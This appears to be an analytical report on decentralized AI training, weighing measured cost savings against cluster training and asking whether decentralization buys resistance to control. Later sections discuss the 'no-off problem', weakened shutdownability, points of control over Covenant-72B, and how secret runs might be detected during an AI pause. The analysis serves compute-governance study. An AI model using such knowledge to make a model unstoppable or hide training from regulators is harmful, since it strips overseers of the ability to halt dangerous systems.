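Jaghouar and colleagues report that generating used about 4.5 times as much computation as updating, and elsewhere round this to four. The ratio probably refers to the hardware's peak speed rather than the arithmetic actually done. Generating takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and updating takes 6, so if the run had used every attempt it generated, generating would have needed a third as much arithmetic as updating. For the ratio of actual arithmetic to reach 4.5, the run would have had to discard about 93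 percent of what it generated.

The system overlapped sending weights, generating samples and updating the model, so the updating GPUs were rarely idle. The model improved only slightly, by 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points on four tests of mathematics, programming and science, and it lost 1.9 points on following instructions. It also failed to learn to think for as long as the user asked, which was one of its two goals. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains mainly to QwQ-32B's earlier reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement.

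Those results show that untrusted machines can supply useful attempts, but not that using them is cheaper than using a cluster. The evidence on cost comes from smaller experiments with known hardware prices.

### Measured savings

| Experiment | Generating machines | Compared with | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 8 to 32 billion parameters | Spot H100s, plus the cluster | Fixed cluster of 8 or 16 H100s | 22–33% |
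| Song and colleagues, 8 billion | RTX 5090s | Fixed cluster of 8 A100s | 33–36% |
| Song and colleagues, 32 billion | 76 RTX 5090s | 10 H100s generating on a fast network | 4.6% |
| Ruan and colleagues, 4 to 14 billion | GPUs from several clouds | Reserved clusters | 17–37% |

Wu et al. and Ruan et al. report how many more tokens they could process per dollar. The table shows this as a reduction in cost per token, which is a smaller percentage. For example, processing 49 percent more tokens per dollar cuts the cost per token by 33 percent.

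Spot machines suit this work because an interruption loses very little of it. In Wu and colleagues' system, another machine can read an unfinished answer and continue it. When half of the generating machines disappeared 200 seconds into a step, continuing the unfinished answers caused 76 percent less delay than restarting them. The researchers simulated the interruptions by replaying a recorded pattern of them on ordinary machines.

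Their saving depends on a very large spot discount. They used average prices across cloud providers and regions, which came to $10.47 per GPU-hour for the fixed cluster and $2.66 for spot H100s. That spot price is close to the $2.74 that ordinary H100s cost in October 2026. Their results imply that the system used about 8 to 11 spot GPUs on average. If all the GPUs had cost the same, it would have processed 12 to 14 percent fewer tokens per dollar than the fixed cluster. It needed a spot discount of roughly 23 to 30 percent to break even.

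Such discounts were still being reported in 2026, when *Spotlight* put spot GPUs at 71.5 percent below the price of reserved ones at the large clouds. But during the shortage some spot machines cost more than the market price of ordinary ones, which would turn the saving into a loss. *Spotlight* also reports that image generators' attempts all finish at about the same time, which leaves the spot GPUs idle during the update.

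Consumer cards lose much of their cost advantage with larger models. Song and colleagues' 76 RTX 5090s cost $26.60 an hour at 35 cents each, while ten H100s cost $27.40 at the October market price. The consumer cards had four times the combined memory speed, so they must have used it much less efficiently, probably because no single card could hold the model. The larger saving with 8 billion parameters is also somewhat overstated, because the researchers priced the older A100s at $3.06 an hour, more than the later market price of an H100. Several of the researchers work at Gradient, whose staff helped develop the software that runs the model on the scattered cards.

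Ruan and colleagues save money mainly by avoiding the extra charge for fast networks and long reservations. Sixteen GPUs from two providers cost $26 to $27 an hour, compared with $32 to $38 for reserved clusters. Training was at most 8.91 percent slower than their calculated ideal for a single datacenter.

### Why INTELLECT-3 used one cluster

Six months after INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect trained a larger model on a single cluster instead of scattered machines. It trained the 106-billion-parameter model on 512 H200 GPUs over two months (*INTELLECT-3*, 2025). In the announcement, the company explains that it trains asynchronously so that the slowest attempts don't hold up the rest, but it doesn't say why it returned to a single cluster.

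*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a stage before reinforcement learning in which the model learned from example answers. That stage used all 512 GPUs together and needed a fast network. Since the cluster was already in place, it was probably simplest to generate attempts there too.

The fast network also let the generating machines switch to new weights in the middle of an answer. Without this mid-answer switching, each step took more than twice as long. At INTELLECT-2's average delivery speed, the larger model's weights would have taken about 48 minutes to arrive, almost as long as two steps but within the eight-step limit Senghaas and colleagues set. Slow connections would therefore have made scattered generation less efficient but still possible.

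Reinforcement learning used 60 servers, 44 of them to generate samples. If scattered machines could have generated the samples at half the cost, Prime Intellect would have saved about 37 percent of this stage's computing bill. The company had already built the software to do this and had a commercial interest in showing that it worked. Its decision not to use scattered machines suggests that it expected a smaller saving, or that the saving didn't justify the extra effort.

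Larger companies instead distribute reinforcement learning because some jobs are too large for one location. Ruan and colleagues report that Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, trained its 1.04-trillion-parameter Composer 2 model across three GPU regions because no single region had room for the whole job. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) also describes large jobs that outgrow one cluster.

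Hyperscale owners can also generate attempts on their own idle chips. If power is available, running an otherwise idle GB200 costs its owner about 14 cents an hour in electricity, or 2 cents per TB/s of memory bandwidth. Per TB/s, that is less than a quarter of the cost of running an idle RTX 5090 at home. Small networks therefore have no cost advantage over a hyperscale owner with spare capacity, even in the work best suited to scattered machines.

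## Whether the extra cost buys resistance to control

Some people would choose decentralized training even if it took more computation and cost more, because they don't want any company or government to be able to stop it. A hyperscale cluster has one address, one owner and one source of money, so an official who wants to license, inspect or shut down a run has to deal with only one company. If hundreds of people in many countries train a model on their own machines and token holders pay for it, there may be no single person or company whose refusal would end the run.

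### What the projects want

Nous Research objects to large companies deciding how AI should behave. It argues that as long as only they can afford to train advanced models, those models will almost certainly follow "a closed entity's vision". Its network, Psyche, coordinates training through the Solana blockchain, which Nous calls "censorship-resistant".

Pluralis Research is more concerned with ownership. In *A Third Path*, its founder, Long (2025), compares AI companies with Standard Oil, which made kerosene cheap and reliable while building a monopoly. Long wants the people who contribute computation to own a share of the model. For those shares to be worth anything, the network has to split the parameters so that no participant ever holds a full copy. Otherwise someone could take the finished model and run it more cheaply elsewhere.

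The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, believes no single entity should control AI training. The company published the weights of Covenant-72B, so anyone can keep a copy.

A published model is very hard to withdraw, however its developer trained it. A group that wants its model to stay available can therefore train it in one cluster and publish the weights. Decentralized training adds protection only until the weights are public. A Pluralis model would depend on its network for as long as anyone used it.

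### Training without an off switch

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, separate two developments that policy discussions often confuse. They call training "distributed" only when one organization coordinates it across several sites, as in linked datacenters, and "decentralised" when it uses machines from a community and has no central coordinator.

A government can still find linked datacenters and order their owner to stop. Decentralized training could make runs harder to detect and could also weaken what Kryś and colleagues call "shutdownability", the option of halting a dangerous or misused model.

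Governments can still exert some control after a model's weights are published, because running a large model for many users takes specialized chips, usually in big datacenters where they can intervene. A network that both trained and ran the model could remove this point of control too.

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes how a model split among participants could keep working as long as enough of them stayed to hold all its parts. If the model earned money, participants would have a reason to stay, and newcomers would have a reason to replace anyone who left. To shut it down, nearly everyone would have to leave at about the same time.

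Better checking of participants' work would make this problem worse. If a network checks only samples, outsiders could pay to ruin a dangerous run by repeatedly joining it and contributing bad work. A network that could verify everything with little extra compute would be immune to this sabotage. Reducing the redundancy factor *r* could therefore make decentralized training both cheaper and harder to stop.

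Long calls this the most significant long-term risk of the approach but still expects decentralization to make AI safer overall, partly because the training data and methods would be public and partly because developers would pool their computers instead of racing one another. The pooling argument is doubtful, because networks can compete as companies do, and participants who share a model's revenue gain from releasing it early. Public training data would help outside researchers, but they would need the network's cooperation to test a model that nobody holds in full.

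### What resistance is worth

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP over ordinary internet links costs about three times as much as a centralized one. As a rough check, Covenant-72B's active participants used about 2.6 times as many GPU-hours as a good cluster would have needed, not counting any loss in what the replicas learned.

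On rented H100s in one datacenter, 10²⁵ useful FLOP cost about $21 million. At three times the price, a decentralized run would cost $64 million. The extra $43 million is worth paying if

**(*q*d − *q*c) × *V* > (*k* − 1) × *C***

*V* is the value of the finished model, *C* is the cost of training it in a cluster and *k* is the cost multiple. *q* is the chance of finishing the run, marked *d* for decentralized training and *c* for training in a cluster. The formula assumes the developer pays the full cost even if somebody stops the run.

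For a company that can lawfully buy or rent a cluster, *q*c is already close to 1. Decentralization can hardly improve on that, and may lower the chance of finishing because participants can leave. If decentralized training costs two or three times as much, the cluster is therefore the better choice for such a company.

If a developer worries that a government or cloud provider might intervene, and the model is worth $500 million, decentralization has to raise the chance of finishing by about 9 percentage points to justify the extra $43 million. A developer who cannot get a cluster at all is choosing between spending $64 million and having no model, so even a high cost multiple may be acceptable.

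In its *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, calls such costs "unappealing, but not prohibitive" for developers with a strong enough motive.

There is little evidence of how much people would pay for resistance to control. The most prominent startups in decentralized AI had raised around $145 million by mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues, but their investors may care more about profit than about independence from governments.

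Decentralized training also takes longer, which gives opponents more time to act. A cluster of 1,000 B200s could have done the computation for Covenant-72B in six days, while the network took between 108 and 150 days. If somebody had a 1 percent chance of stopping the cluster on any given day, the cluster would finish 94 percent of the time. The network would need a daily risk of about 0.04 to 0.06 percent to do equally well.

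### Who could have stopped Covenant-72B?

Covenant-72B had many participants, but they all relied on a few companies and services:

| Point of control | Who held it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Nvidia, and governments that restrict its exports | Prevent new sales |
| Datacenter GPUs | Companies that rent out or house the servers | End a contract or cut the power |
| Choice of updates | Whoever ran the validator of Gauntlet, the checking system | Exclude participants' work |
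| Exchange of updates | Cloudflare, a commercial storage provider | Close participants' accounts |
| Training settings | Covenant AI | Change or end the run |
| Payment | Bittensor, which issues the tokens | Change the rules for rewards |

The run could easily survive losing individual participants. At least 70 contributed at some point, according to *Covenant-72B*, and the reward system attracted replacements quickly. But losing Cloudflare's storage or the validator would have interrupted the whole run.

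Such an interruption might have been short, because the organizers could presumably have moved the files to another storage company and continued from a saved copy of the model. Cutting off the chip supply would have worked more slowly, because participants could have kept using the GPUs they already had.

Covenant AI also made decisions for the whole network during training. When progress slowed late in the run, the organizers reduced the learning rate for the combined updates from 1 to 0.65, and every replica had to use the same value to stay identical to the others. Participants could leave if they disagreed, but the organizers set the terms. The later training that turned the model into a chatbot took place outside the network.

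Psyche depends less on a single storage company, because participants can download the model from one another as well as from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. But *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* says that Nous Research would centrally screen the providers of computing power during the test phase and open the network to everyone later. One obstacle to opening it was that the company had not yet found a practical way to verify strangers' work. A run also pauses when too few participants remain.

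Pluralis Research has spread its training over more machines. It reports that 330 nodes contributed to Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. That comes to about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a nineteenth of the computation for Covenant-72B.

Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training system was fully decentralized yet. They distinguish between systems that synchronize through one server and those in which an organization assigns and monitors the work. A network could stop synchronizing through one server and still depend on an organization to assign and monitor its work.

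### The dispute between Covenant AI and Bittensor

On April 9, 2026, Dare announced that Covenant AI was leaving Bittensor and called the network's governance "decentralization theatre". Three people jointly managed the account that approves changes to Bittensor's software. Dare alleged that Jacob Steeves, the network's co-founder, effectively controlled this group and made changes whenever he wanted.

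Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant AI by:

- suspending the flow of new tokens to its projects
- removing its power to moderate its own discussion channels
- shutting down some of its infrastructure on the network
- selling large amounts of its tokens during disagreements

Steeves denied this the next day, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports. He said that he could not suspend new tokens and that he had sold some of his holdings because Covenant AI's projects were not running. He said the sales amounted to less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism, but said that he later restored this ability. He wrote that he did not know what the accusation about infrastructure meant.

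Steeves did not respond to the most important allegation, that he controlled the three-person group, so it remains unresolved. Gaspar, who has a financial interest in Bittensor, thinks Steeves refuted many of the allegations.

A network that distributes money according to investment also gives its richest investors influence over what it trains, even if nobody can override the rules. Steeves acknowledged that his sales affected how much new TAO the projects received under the rules of the time, but said that any other holder's sales would have done the same. That may be true, but a large holder can reduce a project's income far more than a small one can.

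Covenant AI also had a lot of power over other investors. According to Gaspar, it sold all its project tokens when it left, and their prices fell by as much as 40 percent almost immediately. TAO dropped 15 percent within two hours. Steeves responded with a plan to make project owners lock up their tokens, so investors could see in advance when an owner was preparing to leave and could move their support to another team. Bittensor also aimed to fully decentralize its governance by the end of 2026.

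The dispute did not affect the training of Covenant-72B, which had ended by February. Covenant AI said it would continue decentralized training outside Bittensor. A developer that can leave a network has some protection from the people who run it, but if it leaves, it has to find another way to pay for computation.

### Why a large run is hard to hide

A training run can be hard to stop and still be easy to notice. The projects described here announce their runs publicly to attract participants, and any run that recruits strangers is hard to keep secret. A secret run needs participants its organizer can trust, and probably one organization to pay them, which brings back the single owner that decentralization was supposed to remove.

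Extra hardware and people also increase the risk of discovery. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a secret run under an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development. The operation would need many sites, and any technician who visited them could report it. With chip tracking, inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that such a run could stay secret.

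The risk that someone reports a secret training run grows quickly with the number of people who know about it. If each of *n* people has an independent 0.1 percent chance of reporting it, the run stays secret with probability 0.999^*n*. That is 90 percent for 100 people, 37 percent for 1,000 and less than 1 percent for 5,000. Real employees influence one another, so these numbers are only illustrative.

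The need for more computation also makes chip controls more effective. If a decentralized run needs three times as many GPU-hours, its organizers have to obtain three times as many chips or train for three times as long. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful because the new training methods change how developers can use chips but don't reduce the number they need.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports a similar view from Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can use computing power to regulate AI. They point out that only about a dozen companies own enough datacenter computing power to train frontier models, even across many sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of computing power. Reinforcement learning could weaken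 this argument because it is easier to distribute across sites.

### What datacenter rules cannot reach

Governments that enforce AI rules through large datacenters cannot enforce them on models that people can train elsewhere. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects therefore limit which models such rules can cover. As decentralized networks grow, they can train larger models that the rules don't cover.

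Epoch AI still expects decentralized training to stay behind the frontier this decade. The computation used in the largest decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. But Epoch AI doubts that the networks can gather enough hardware to keep growing this fast.

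Supporters often cite Bitcoin as proof that payments can attract enormous amounts of hardware. According to Long's estimate, Bitcoin mining used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times as much power as 350,000 H100s. But AI hardware costs much more per watt. Epoch AI values Bitcoin's mining equipment and infrastructure at about $30 billion, which would pay for an AI site of only about 1 gigawatt. A site that size would still be enough for a frontier run, but no decentralized AI network has attracted anything close to $30 billion.

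Clark thinks distributed training could eventually shift control of the frontier from a few companies to a larger collective if it catches up. Even if it doesn't, distributed networks will be able to train more capable models as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run no larger than Covenant-72B's could produce a model as good as those from today's 10²⁶-FLOP runs in about five years. At nine times a year, it would take about two and a half years. Growth in the network would shorten both periods.

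Governments and companies could use that time to prepare. Kryś and colleagues suggest that intervention may be unnecessary if decentralized AI stays well behind the frontier and people can develop adequate defenses before it reaches dangerous capabilities. They also see possible benefits, such as less concentrated power and ways to train on private data without giving it to a central company.
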